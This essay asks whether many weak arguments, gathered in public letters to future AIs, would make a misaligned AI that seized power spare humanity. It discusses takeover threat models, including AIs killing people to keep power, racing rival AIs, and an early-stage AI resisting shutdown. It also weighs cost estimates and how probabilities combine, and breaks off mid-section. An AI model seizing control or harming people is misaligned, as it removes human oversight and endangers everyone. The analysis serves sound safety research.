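# How to weigh many weak arguments that AI will spare humanity

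## The question and the reasons that have been offered

Most writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence deals with how AI systems might take control of the world from people, and how to prevent it. Fewer authors have considered what would happen to people afterwards. An AI that had taken power might kill everyone, but since 2007 several authors have collected reasons why it might let people live. It might find them useful, care about them a little, or suspect that somebody is watching. Hardly any of these reasons look strong alone, and some of these authors say so. The question is whether many small reasons to spare people would add up to real protection.

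### Takeover and survival

A takeover occurs when misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world without humans agreeing to it. An AI is misaligned when its goals go seriously against what its makers intended. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses the terms in nearly this way. It excludes cases where AIs gained their power by trading with people and largely kept their side of the deals, and cases where a group of humans controls the AI, whatever that group does with it.

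Redwood Research gives three main ways an AI takeover could kill people. First, killing many people might make the takeover more likely to succeed, or make power easier to keep. Second, after the takeover, the AIs might expand their industry until the oceans boil or the biosphere is gone, killing people as a by-product. Third, an AI might actively want people dead, or want to alter them so thoroughly that it amounts to killing them. Redwood Research thinks this third route is unlikely but does not dismiss it.

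Sparing humanity means that a lasting population of people, continuous with those now alive, survives the takeover. This is a higher bar than avoiding extinction. Redwood Research counts a takeover as causing extinction only if it leads to the death of every human within 300 years, and a person whose brain the AI scans and runs on a computer (an "upload") does not count as dead if that person would accept this on reflection. An AI that kept forty people in a sealed habitat, or kept only willing uploads, would therefore avoid extinction without sparing humanity. Keeping the Earth in good condition also takes more of an AI's resources than keeping people alive in a shelter on a ruined planet, and the shelter takes more than the uploads, so a motive strong enough to secure one of these outcomes may be too weak to secure another.

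Whether AI will take over and whether people would survive it are separate questions. The second is about a conditional probability, the chance that people survive if AI takes over. Someone can expect a takeover and still expect to live through it. The word "doom" can hide this difference. In *quick polls on agi doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, 21 people answered a question about what counts as "doom", and about 80 per cent of them did not include disempowerment. The sample is tiny, but it shows that two people who both put doom at 30 per cent may be forecasting different events. Even if people survived a takeover, Redwood Research expects that they would have lost their power and that the long-run future would probably be much worse for it.

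A weak reason, finally, is a consideration that, taken alone, makes it only slightly more likely that an AI would spare people.

### Letters to a future AI

Many of the reasons come from public messages to AIs that do not exist yet. In 2007 Rolf Nelson publicly promised that, if people ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate possible rogue AIs and switch off any copy that destroyed humanity, so that a real rogue AI could never be sure it was not a copy. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, calls this the most explicit earlier attempt to influence a future AI by writing to it, and cites others. J. Storrs Hall opened his book *Beyond AI* (2007) with a letter urging future AIs to keep their consciences, since a conscience would help them cooperate with one another. The artist George Widener makes intricate pictures out of digits that he believes only a future AI will be able to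 solve, hoping that AIs will keep people around as entertainment.

Alexey Turchin's own contribution was to gather every argument he could think of into one text. *Message to Any Future AI* sorts around forty arguments into five kinds of message. An earlier version, which he entered for a prize in AI alignment (Turchin, 2017), already had this structure, and the 2021 revision keeps it.

"Explanation messages" are advice for an AI that is still improving itself. Turchin argues that it should obey its makers, let them switch it off, change itself slowly and avoid doing anything irreversible, because all of this serves whatever goal it has. Some of that advice is meant to prevent a takeover and has little to do with sparing people after one. "Easter eggs" are hints that the world is not what it seems, above all that the AI is living in a simulation, perhaps one inside another, whose makers want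 to see how it treats people. "Philosophical landmines" are problems that might bring an AI to a halt, such as why anything exists at all, or whether any final goal has a point. The fourth kind, which Turchin calls the "AI elf", is a bargain in which humans bring the AI into existence and it is benevolent to them in return, whatever its final goal. Any aliens or simulation owners who are watching take this as a sign that they can trust it. The fifth kind is the argument that living people may be worth more to the AI than the atoms in their bodies.

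Turchin's arguments vary in quality. One is that people could sort garbage. Another is that human consciousness might be holding the universe together. He gives this a probability of about one in a thousand at most, but thinks that would be enough to influence an AI. "Surely, most arguments like this are weak," he writes of one batch, adding that he is collecting all the independent arguments he can, "hoping that at least one will work".

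In 2023 James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller published their own letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*. It reused many of Turchin's arguments, including those about the simulation, aliens and the few resources needed to keep people alive, and added more about markets, morality and other branches of the universe. Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter, keeping much of its wording and adding several reasons: information seems rare in the observable universe and plentiful on Earth, humans may be the only beings who create meaning as well as process data, and an AI might like to show visiting aliens the "garden" of Earth.

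Chakrabarti also states his request unusually clearly. He begs the AI not to "Replace" people, which he defines as killing them, enslaving them, making them suffer materially more than they do now, or wrecking the ecological conditions they need. The definition excludes ruling the accessible universe, provided the rule is very unlikely to bring those harms, so in effect he concedes the takeover. Near the end he asks for even less, a deferral of perhaps some hundreds of years, which would not spare humanity if the AI then ended the arrangement.

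### Four families of reasons

The entries on these lists fall into four families: ethics, use, unseen observers and low cost.

The ethical reasons assume that the AI values people for their own sake, or might come to. In the simplest case, an AI trained on human writing ends up with a faint dislike of killing people and works around them, as someone might carry a spider outside instead of killing it. Miller and his co-authors also raise the possibility of a universal morality that science or mathematics could discover. An AI that has not found it yet may find it later, and may then be glad that it did not exterminate anyone. They separately urge an AI that believes its values match human values, but still wants humanity gone, to check its reasoning for a sign error.

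Some reasons for sparing people depend on their usefulness to the AI, not on its goodwill. Suppose an AI sees no purpose for people today but expects to know far more in a thousand years. If it keeps them, it can still kill them later, whereas killing them now would be very hard to undo. The value of keeping that choice open, called option value, is the first reason in the 2023 letter. Turchin points out that each person also carries information that an AI could preserve with few resources but could hardly reconstruct. A living humanity would also make it easier to simulate human history, which an AI might want to do to work out what kinds of alien AI it is likely to meet. Chakrabarti argues that variety is useful because human thinking may differ from the AI's own in some way that complements it. Another reason is trade, and Turchin personally offers to repay the AI the price of his atoms,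 in paperclips if it likes.

The third family of reasons relies on somebody the AI cannot see. In the simulation argument, an AI that seems to be in sole charge of the world cannot rule out that its world is a test, and that whoever runs the test will shut it down if it kills the people inside. Aliens could also give the AI a reason to spare people, if they are already watching the Earth or if the AI meets them later and they ask what became of its makers. So could another AI that shares human values and is hiding. Miller and his co-authors add that a programmer may have hidden code in the AI that will harm it if it turns on people.

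The strangest argument in this family relies on acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. The 2023 letter applies this idea to an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which history keeps splitting into branches that have no contact with each other. In some branches, humans may have built AI safely. Those humans could work out what a hostile AI in another branch would want, and provide some of it in their own branch only if that AI would spare the people in its branch. If the AI can predict this policy, it has a reason to keep people alive.

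Some entries belong to more than one family. An AI that saved a few humans to trade with aliens would be using them, but only because it expected to meet someone who cared about them. The argument from markets, that an AI should respect human property so that other powerful AIs will trust it with theirs, also belongs to more than one family.

Low cost differs in kind from the other three families of reasons because it doesn't by itself give an AI a motive to spare anyone. Both letters argue that looking after humanity would take a tiny part of the resources a powerful AI could command, and Turchin calculates a figure from the mass of a space station large enough for everyone. But someone who has no wish for a newspaper won't buy one even for a penny, while someone with the faintest wish might. Redwood Research reasons about AIs in the same way. If they had effectively all power and no motive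 of any kind to keep people alive, everyone would die, but keeping people alive through an industrial expansion would take so few resources that an extremely small motive could be enough for them to do it. That motive has to come from one of the other three families.

### The reader the authors have in mind

These letters are addressed to an AI that is indifferent to people. A kind AI would not need persuading, and Turchin tells any AI that is truly benevolent, and knows it, to ignore his message. Miller and his co-authors mostly assume a reader that neither loves nor hates people and could find another use for their atoms, an idea they borrow from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth, including everyone on it, into paperclips.

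Turchin narrows this further to what he calls a "Young AI", which has begun to improve itself and already outthinks people but is not yet a superintelligence. He considers this the most dangerous stage, since people can still try to switch the AI off and rival systems put it under pressure to act quickly. He also thinks a text might do some good at this stage, because he expects a self-improving AI to read what humans have written about AI before it reads much else. Chakrabarti hopes that his letter will end up in developers' training data.

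A reader of the 2017 version objected that arguments from someone with such an obvious interest in the conclusion would be poor evidence to an AI. Turchin answered that some of his entries are deals, and that in a deal his motive helps because it makes him more likely to keep his word. He gave Nelson's promise as another case. A clever enough AI could think of most arguments on its own, but it could not work out by reasoning alone whether anybody had made such a promise.

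The letters are long because Miller and his co-authors do not know what kind of AI will read them. They say they cannot predict the AI's utility function (its ranking of possible outcomes), its view of decision theory (the rules by which it chooses between actions), the state of the world or what other powerful agents will exist. Any of these unknowns can determine whether a given reason persuades the AI. For example, the threat of a simulation will not matter to an AI that cares only about what happens in the real world, and an AI that considers only what its actions cause will not be moved by acausal trade. Miller and his co-authors end both letters by asking the AI to think of more reasons, because they expect to have missed some good ones.

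Having many reasons can therefore help in two ways. First, a longer list makes it more likely that whichever AI people build will find at least one reason convincing. Second, an AI that finds no single reason convincing might still give each one a little weight, and together they might outweigh the small disadvantage of keeping people alive. Turchin counts on both. He hopes that at least one argument will work, and he also writes that several dozen weak reasons have a total probability that is "not negligible".

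## How weak reasons combine

Turchin's two hopes require different calculations. One is the chance that at least one of forty arguments succeeds. The other is whether forty weak motives in a single mind together outweigh what that mind would lose by acting on them. A third calculation applies when the reasons are evidence for a claim, such as that AIs trained on human writing come to care about people. Writers easily confuse the three because each combines many small numbers into a larger one, but the calculations need different inputs and go wrong in different ways.

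### Routes, motives and evidence

An alternative route is a way for people to survive that would be enough by itself, as one open bridge is enough for somebody who wants to cross a river. Suppose the routes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. If they are independent, the chance that every one fails is the product of their separate chances of failing, so the chance that at least one works is:

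1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy*, an entry in an online catalogue of faulty reasoning, illustrates this with a pack of cards. The chance of drawing an ace is 1 in 13. If you draw an ace, put it back and shuffle, the chance of drawing another is still 1 in 13, but if you leave it out, the chance falls to 1 in 17.

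Motives work differently because no single one has to be enough. Suppose an AI would give up an amount v₁ of its resources for the sake of one motive, v₂ for another, and so on, and that keeping people alive costs it c. It spares them if:

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > c

Ten motives worth one unit each will certainly outweigh a drawback of eight units, though any one of them alone would lose. The formula for routes would give a chance of zero here, because no single motive is a route. A reader of Jonah Sinick's 2013 essay *Many weak arguments vs one relatively strong argument* gave an everyday example. For years this reader had scoffed at smartphones for lacking a "killer app", one program good enough to justify the phone, but many slightly useful apps turned out to justify it together.

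Any motive for killing people is subtracted from the sum, and a benefit listed under two names counts only once. The argument from low cost also applies here, because it implies that c is small.

Evidence multiplies. The formula uses odds: a claim with a probability of 10 per cent has odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

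new odds = old odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

If the odds of a claim start at 1 to 9, three separate pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, raise them to 8 to 9, a probability of 47 per cent. But if all three rest on the same observation, like three newspapers reporting one interview, only one factor of 2 counts, and the odds rise to just 2 to 9, or 18 per cent. To multiply the ratios, the pieces of evidence must be independent of one another both if the claim is true and if it is false.

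A route is weak if it has a low probability, a motive is weak if it has little strength, and evidence is weak if its likelihood ratio is near 1. One fact can bear on more than one of these. For example, an experiment suggesting that AIs care slightly about people is evidence that a future AI would have that motive, and the motive might be strong enough to be a route to survival on its own.

### Ten routes at 5 per cent

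Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of working. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 40 per cent, much higher than the chance for any single route.

Now suppose all ten routes depend on a shared precondition that has a 10 per cent chance of holding. If it holds, each route has a 50 per cent chance of working, independently of the rest; otherwise none of them works. Each route still has a 5 per cent chance overall, so someone estimating them one at a time would write down the same list as before. But the total is now 10 per cent times the chance of at least one head in ten coin tosses, or just under 10 per cent. If whatever makes one route work makes them all work, the total is 5 per cent, and nine of the ten entries add nothing to it.

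In intermediate cases, the ten routes might form two groups of five or five pairs, each with its own precondition. At the other extreme, if no two routes could work in the same world, the probability that at least one works is the sum of their individual probabilities.

| How the ten routes are related | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| No two can work together | 50% |
| Independent | 40% |
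| Five pairs, each pair with its own 10% precondition | 32% |
| Two groups of five, each with its own 10% precondition | 18% |
| One 10% precondition for all ten | just under 10% |
| All stand or fall together | 5% |

Every row uses the same ten individual estimates. Without some view of how the routes are related, we can conclude only that the total is between 5 and 50 per cent.

A shared precondition also limits the total. Ten more routes of the same kind would raise it from 40 to 64 per cent if the routes were independent, but if they all depended on a single precondition, it would stay just under 10 per cent however many were added. Finding out whether the precondition holds would help more. If it did, the original ten routes would give a total of more than 99 per cent.

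One test for independence is to ask whether the failure of one route would change the chances of the others. If the routes are independent, the next still has a 5 per cent chance. With the shared precondition, one failure makes the precondition less likely to hold, and the next route's chance drops to 2.6 per cent. After five failures, it is below 0.2 per cent. Someone who would lose confidence in the rest of a list if one entry failed does not really think the entries are independent.

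When the reasons are motives, a common cause can raise or lower the chance that they are enough for the AI to spare people. Suppose there are ten possible motives, all equally strong, and the AI has an even chance of having each one. If sparing people takes at least four of them, independent motives are enough 83 per cent of the time. If it takes at least eight, they are enough only about 5 per cent of the time. If a single fact about the AI's training instead decides whether it has all ten or none, the chance is 50 per cent in both cases. The common cause therefore lowers the chance when independent motives would probably have been enough, but raises it when so many are needed that independent motives would rarely be enough.

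### Spare generators

Engineers deal with the same problem in machines. A nuclear power station has spare pumps and generators so that no single breakdown matters much. But one flood or bad maintenance procedure can disable several of them, which is called a common-cause failure. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these failures as important contributors to risk in the safety assessments of commercial nuclear plants.

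The simplest way to allow for them is the beta-factor model. It splits each component's probability of failure, q, into two parts. A fraction β of it comes from causes that disable every component at once, and the rest comes from causes that strike components separately. For n components, the chance that all of them fail is then roughly:

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Two generators that each fail to start 1 time in 100 would both fail 1 time in 10,000 if their failures were independent. With β at an illustrative 10 per cent, both fail about 1 time in 925. A third generator would make the system a hundred times safer if failures were independent, but with the common cause it makes hardly any difference, because all three still fail about 1 time in 1,000. Nearly all the remaining danger is in the βq term, which adding generators does not reduce.

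The beta-factor model is crude because a common cause disables either every component or none. Ma and colleagues note that assessments of nuclear plants mostly use the alpha-factor model or another with several parameters. These models allow for a cause that disables, say, two components out of four, much as the groups and pairs in the table allow for preconditions that only some routes share.

Unlike a generator, which nearly always works, a weak reason to spare people nearly always fails. The engineer therefore worries about a rare joint failure, while the question here is how often at least one reason works. Wrongly assuming independence makes the chance that both generators fail look eleven times too small. With the ten routes, the same mistake lowers the estimated chance of total failure by only a third, from 90 per cent to 60, but it quadruples the estimated chance of survival, from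 10 per cent to 40.

Engineers can also estimate the parameters from records of past failures. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, keeps a database for this purpose with Idaho National Laboratory, covering common-cause failures in the country's commercial reactors. No such record exists for AI takeovers, so any β for the reasons on Turchin's list has to come from arguing about what each reason depends on.

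### The Sally Clark case

The best-known case of wrongly assumed independence comes from an English murder trial. Sally Clark's baby sons died suddenly, Christopher in December 1996 and Harry in January 1998. In November 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both. Another possible explanation was that both had died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death. The paediatrician Sir Roy Meadow testified about how rare that would be.

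His figures came from a large study that put the risk at 1 in 8,543 births for families like the Clarks, with no smoker in the house, at least one wage, and a mother who was not both under 27 and having a later child. Asked for the chance of two such deaths, Meadow said, according to the Court of Appeal's 2003 judgment on the website of The National Archives, that "you have to multiply 1 in 8,543 times 1 in 8,543", which gives about 1 in 73 million. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National four years running and winning every time. (Four wins at 1 in 80 actually come to about 1 in 41 million.)

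Philip Dawid explained the error in *Sally Clark Appeal*, a statement on the use of statistics at the trial. Squaring the figure is right only if the second child's risk stays at 1 in 8,543 after the first child has died of SIDS. But brothers share genes and a home. If some unmeasured feature of either makes SIDS more likely, the first death is evidence that the feature is present, so the second child is at greater risk. Dawid rejected the idea that independence is a natural default when nobody knows better, calling it "a very extreme and a priori unreasonable position".

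Suppose, for illustration, that one family in a hundred carries a hidden predisposition, and all cot deaths occur in those families. The overall rate can still be 1 in 8,543, but the rate within those families is about 1 in 85. Two deaths then happen in about one family in 730,000, a hundred times as often as squaring suggests. The predisposition corresponds to the shared precondition in the table. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) said that the 1 in 73 million figure had "no statistical basis" and was unsuitable even as a rough estimate, because the error was probably very large and in one direction.

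One of the study's editors told the jury that squaring the figure was an illegitimate oversimplification, and the judge warned them against convicting on statistics. But the jury did not see the study's caveat that its figures left out other factors that might run in families. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because of new evidence that Harry might have died naturally. According to the summary of the ruling in LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a digest for London criminal solicitors, the use of the statistics would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal.

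Meadow's mistake led him to underestimate the chance that two bad things would happen together. Someone who counts on a list of reasons and makes the same mistake will underestimate the chance that all of them fail.

Dawid thought a different error mattered more. Double cot deaths are very rare, but so are double murders, and since one of them (or something else) had happened, the two explanations had to be compared. Using made-up numbers, he supposed that two cot deaths occur in 1 family in 5 million and two murders in 1 in 15 million. Among 150 million families like the Clarks, 30 would then have two cot deaths and 10 would have two murders, so the odds of murder against cot death would be 1 to 3. He also supposed that the medical findings had a probability of 1 in 20 after murder and 1 in 100 after cot death. Both probabilities are low, but only their ratio affects the answer. It multiplies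 the odds by five, making them 5 to 3, which is a 62.5 per cent probability of murder.

### Leaky buckets

Philosophers of religion argued for decades about whether weak arguments for the existence of God add up. In *God and Philosophy* (1966), the atheist Antony Flew attacked people who admit that some proof of God fails but still want to use it as a "pointer". He compared such proofs to leaky buckets, and saw no reason why ten of them should hold water when one does not. Alasdair MacIntyre had already complained in 1959 that "three fallacious arguments are no better than one".

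Richard Swinburne (2004), in *The Existence of God*, quotes both men and replies that they are wrong even about strict proofs. Neither "All students have long hair" nor "Smith is a student" proves on its own that Smith has long hair, but together they form a valid proof. He thinks the point is even more obvious for evidence short of proof. Blood on Smith's hands hardly makes it probable that he murdered Mrs Jones, and neither does his motive of gaining from her death or his presence near the scene at the time, but all three together may well make it probable. Swinburne therefore distinguishes arguments that make a conclusion more probable than it would otherwise be from arguments that make it more probable than not, and holds that several arguments of the first kind can together make a conclusion more probable than not.

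A fallacious argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, so ten of them leave the odds unchanged. An argument with a ratio of 1.2 is weak, but ten independent ones multiply the odds by about six. Both sides are therefore right about something, since Flew's image fits arguments with no force and Swinburne's clues each have a little. Routes work the same way, and one with no chance of succeeding adds nothing to a list. The letters to future AIs contain both kinds of reason, so one has to decide which have some force and which have none before combining them.

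Swinburne's clues also show how evidence can overlap. If Smith found the body, he would have been near the scene and got blood on his hands whether or not he was the killer, so the two clues together are little stronger than one. Swinburne allows for this by taking the arguments one at a time and asking how much each adds to, or takes away from, the force of those before it. The likelihood ratio for the second piece of evidence has to take the first as given, and if the second adds no information beyond the first, the ratio is 1.

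Basil Mitchell, who held the same Oxford chair before Swinburne, defended a cumulative case for religious belief in 1973 without using formal probabilities. *Basil Mitchell*, Brown's (2013) memoir for the British Academy, describes how he looked at arguments in history, science and literary criticism, where the evidence is too tangled for neat proofs. One of his examples is a dispute over whether the poet Andrew Marvell was hostile to Cromwell. Critics who think he was have to read one apparently friendly poem as ironic. Their opponents can take the poem at face value, but they have to admit that Marvell uses irony elsewhere. How much the poem counts for depends on how one reads everything else, so nobody can give it a fixed weight.

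That is a fair warning to anyone who wants to assign probabilities to forty arguments, but informal judgement can be hard to check. William Abraham, a former student of Mitchell's, doubted that any one person could set out a justification of this kind, because the considerations are so subtle and numerous. If nobody can set it out, nobody can check whether it counts the same consideration twice. Anyone who does a rough calculation at least has to say which reasons are separate.

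### Many weak arguments or one strong one

Sinick's essay makes the general case for relying on many weak arguments. He had tried to settle hard questions, including how much philanthropists should do about risks from AI, by looking for one fairly strong argument, but his opinions kept swinging as new evidence came in. People whose opinions held up better seemed to rely on many weak arguments, some of which he had thought too poor to mention.

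Sinick's worked example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises people's earnings, on average. He gives six weak arguments for it, including that graduates in such subjects earn more and that employers may take the degree as a sign of intelligence. Each argument has a plausible counterargument. But if each counterargument independently had an even chance of defeating its argument, all six would succeed only about 1.5 per cent of the time. Sinick settles on about 90 per cent confidence in the claim rather than 98.5 per cent. He notes that one counterargument, that hard subjects lower people's grades, appears twice.

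This reasoning confuses two kinds of calculation. The 1.5 per cent is the chance that no argument survives, calculated as if each argument were a route to the claim. Some of his arguments would be enough for the claim if they survived. For example, if the degree really does persuade employers to pay more, and nothing cancels the effect, then earnings go up. Others are only evidence. Conventional wisdom favours the claim, but it might be a decent guide in general and still be wrong about this. Even if an argument like that survives, the claim may be false, so we need likelihood ratios to work out how much the argument supports it.

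The most serious danger, which Sinick himself named, is that one cause may lie behind all the evidence. He thought this was usually why capable people go wrong with this method. He imagined an investor looking at a start-up. The sector is growing, the investor's colleagues like the start-up, the project looks good in itself, and impressive people are joining. All four could be effects of a bubble. If there is one, it is making the sector grow, the colleagues haven't spotted it, the investor has absorbed the enthusiasm, and the impressive people are following everyone else.

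Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a related distinction in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Someone using sequence thinking puts everything into one model, making a best guess at each step and accepting whatever follows. Someone using cluster thinking considers a decision from several perspectives, works out what each implies, and gives more weight to the perspectives that seem robust, meaning that they would probably hold up under more information and thought. They also cap the weight of the shaky ones, so a very uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another counts for no more than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising.

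One of Karnofsky's examples of a long sequence is the economist Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Hanson lists ten propositions that must all be true and gives each a probability of 50 to 80 per cent, so the probability that all ten are true is between 0.1 and 11 per cent. If one of them should have been given 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson forgot an eleventh that unlikely, the answer would be too high by orders of magnitude. People also make the opposite error, the multiple-stage fallacy, by giving each of many stages too low a probability. Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking usually leads to better decisions, while sequence thinking tends to produce more new ideas, clearer discussion and deeper understanding.

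The distinction matters for some entries on Turchin's list. His one-in-a-thousand argument about human consciousness can affect an AI's decision only if the AI multiplies that chance by the size of the loss and acts on the product. The argument would have little effect on an AI that capped the weight of uncertain arguments.

Even with the cap, five perspectives that rest on the same assumption still get five votes. Karnofsky comes close to addressing this when he advises asking whether other arguments, "using substantially different mental models", reach the same conclusion. He also says he is defending cluster thinking as a way to make decisions, not to arrive at correct beliefs. Whether an AI would spare people is a question about what to believe, and limiting each perspective's vote does not produce a probability.

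Many weak arguments together deserve trust when they could fail for different reasons and any single strong argument would depend on steps that nobody can check. Sinick is probably right that this describes most questions about people and institutions. One strong argument is better when the answer depends mostly on a single fact. If ten routes to AI sparing humanity share a precondition, a good argument about that precondition is more useful than any number of extra routes that share it, and someone busy collecting routes may never look for that argument.

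### How hard somebody looked

Weak arguments are also easy to find. One person replying to Sinick assumed that anybody can construct them for any position, whereas strong arguments are rare. He therefore expected a debater with a strong argument to use it and leave out the weak ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about another of Sinick's examples, the physicist Roger Penrose's theory of consciousness. He said Sinick could probably have found "hordes and hordes" of weak arguments against the theory, but already had strong ones and hadn't bothered to look. The number of arguments on each side may depend as much on who was motivated to search as on who is right.

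The formula for evidence can account for this if one describes the evidence accurately. Suppose a claim starts at 10 per cent and someone produces forty arguments for it, each with an apparent likelihood ratio of 1.1. Multiplied together, they would raise the claim to 83 per cent. But a person who set out to find forty arguments, and was good at it, might have succeeded 90 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. If all one learns is that the search succeeded, the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 80, and the claim rises only to about 11 per cent. The number of arguments is therefore very little evidence, but the arguments count for more if one can inspect them and see that some are better than a search on behalf of a false claim would have turned up.

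This problem affects routes and motives less, because the effort spent finding a route doesn't change whether it is open, and an AI that cares slightly about people does so whether or not anyone asked it to. The way the search is done still affects the total. Someone who wants a long list will be tempted to give an entry 5 per cent when it deserves 0.5 per cent, and to enter the same idea twice in different words. Someone looking for reasons to spare people will also miss reasons to kill them, which belong in the same calculation and which Turchin had no reason to look for. The list would be fairer if both searches got equal time, preferably with one of them led by someone who expects the opposite answer.

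## The view that the reasons add up because sparing people is cheap

An AI spares people if its motives for doing so together outweigh what it would give up. Anyone who wants to show that weak motives are enough can look for more of them, as Turchin did, or argue that the AI would give up very little. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the second argument in replies to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Soares had explained why an AI with no interest in people would use them and their planet as raw material. Christiano guessed that the AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by doing so, and wrote that with so little at stake, "even tiny preferences one way or the other will dominate". A faint wish to see people dead would be as decisive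 as a faint wish to see them live, so the argument works only if the AI's motives favour people on balance.

A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens, or showing respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar argument in May 2026, in a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). He wrote that "any tiny motivation is enough", and suggested that an AI might keep some people out of nostalgia, to honour promises it had made to win human allies, or to run experiments on them.

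The small share of resources needed to spare people also changes how motives combine. If sparing people takes a billionth of the AI's resources, ten motives that would each lead it to give up a ten-billionth would only just be enough together, but one motive that would lead it to give up a millionth would provide a thousand times what is needed. Nearly any motive the AI really has would then be enough by itself, so people's survival depends on the chance that it has at least one.

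### Matter, energy and time

Published estimates of what an AI would give up by sparing people are based on different quantities and compare them with different totals. Turchin counts the mass of a habitat. Eliezer Yudkowsky counts sunlight in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024). Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes on deaths from a takeover, mainly counts lost time.

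| Source | What the cost covers | Size | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin | A space habitat for everyone | Under 1 in 100 billion | Easily available solid matter in the inner Solar System |
| MIRI | The sunlight that falls on Earth | 1 in 2.2 billion | The Sun's output |
| MacAskill | Everything civilisation now uses | 1 in 10 trillion | The Solar System's resources |
| Christiano | All that an AI would gain by killing people | 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion | The AI's resources |
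| Redwood Research | Delay while people move into shelters | Well under 1 in a billion | Everything the AIs could ever reach |
| Redwood Research | Keeping people only as uploads | About 1 in a trillion | Everything the AIs could ever reach |

Turchin starts from the International Space Station, which he puts at 300 tons for six people, and assumes that an AI could manage with 10 tons a person. A station for all of humanity would weigh about 100 billion tons. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much, and makes up about half of the solid matter within easy reach. The 10-ton assumption hardly matters, because even at the space station's 50 tons a person, humanity would need only about 1 part in 24 billion of that matter. Turchin leaves out energy, computing and building time, which he expects to be small for a superintelligence.

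Yudkowsky rejects the conclusion, but his estimates of the resources needed are just as small. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping everyone alive would take 800 billion watts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He objects that needing few resources doesn't give an AI a motive to spare people. The Earth's share of the Sun's output corresponds to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Christiano and Greenblatt accept this, and argue only about an AI that already has some motive to spare people.

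Greenblatt thinks the main drawback of sparing people, for a patient AI, is delay. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, then resume. He expects this to take less than a month, and very probably less than a year. Christiano also guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and says that MIRI's own picture of extremely fast progress implies a delay of only hours or days.

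A rough calculation shows why a month is so cheap. Suppose AIs spread outwards at close to the speed of light and eventually settle a sphere with a radius of R light years. Starting one year late makes the radius one light year shorter, and since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the share lost is about:

3 ÷ R

If R is a billion light years, a year's delay loses about 1 part in 300 million, and a month's delay loses about 1 part in 4 billion. If the AIs can go as far as the expansion of the universe allows, roughly 16 billion light years, a month's delay loses about 1 part in 60 billion.

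To keep the Earth intact as well, the AI would have to do more of its industrial growth in space. Greenblatt puts the extra delay at under three years and probably under one, so the AI would still lose about a billionth of what it could reach. Uploading people might take about as long as sheltering them, because the AI would have to round them up and scan them before it wrecked their environment.

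The choice of total matters most for sparing the planet itself, since a habitat for everyone would take only a small share of the resources by either measure. The Earth is a negligible part of all the galaxies an AI could reach, but Turchin compares it with the inner Solar System, where keeping it would mean giving up more than keeping anything else. He admits that an AI in a hurry to surround the Sun with solar collectors would take the Earth apart, though he hopes that its strong gravity would make asteroids more attractive to mine.

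These estimates assume that the AI is patient. Greenblatt says a very small motive to spare people would fail if waiting a month made the AI lose much more than one millionth of what it values. An AI that discounted the future at 3 per cent a year, as a government might when appraising a new railway, would lose about one part in 400 by waiting a month, which is ten million times the 1 in 4 billion above. To lose no more than one part in a million, it would need a discount rate below about 0.0012 per cent a year. Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they would care less about distant rewards and be more willing to accept a deal from people. AIs that do take over should therefore be more patient than AIs in general, though nobody has shown that they would be patient enough.

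When AIs compete, even a short delay can do one of them serious harm. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every month. If one stops for a month to build shelters, its share of the total falls from a half to a third. Christiano considers this sort of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Going a few days faster gains AIs as a group almost nothing, but one AI may gain a great deal by it while the others lose. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cites earlier work showing that a small fraction of one solar system would be enough to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy, so a patient AI could expand without using up the Earth. But the report also examines what a civilisation should do if it wants to settle space before a rival, which may be another part of the same civilisation.

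MacAskill argues that only a tiny fraction of AIs would need to care a tiny amount about people. Having more AIs raises the chance that one of them cares, but it also makes a race for resources more likely, and an AI that pauses for people's sake may lose the resources it meant to spend on them. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing that each will contribute some of the resources. Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, this obstacle to sparing people would rarely arise.

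### Turchin's inequality

Turchin tries to cover every stage of an AI's growth with one formula. With shorter symbols than his, it reads:

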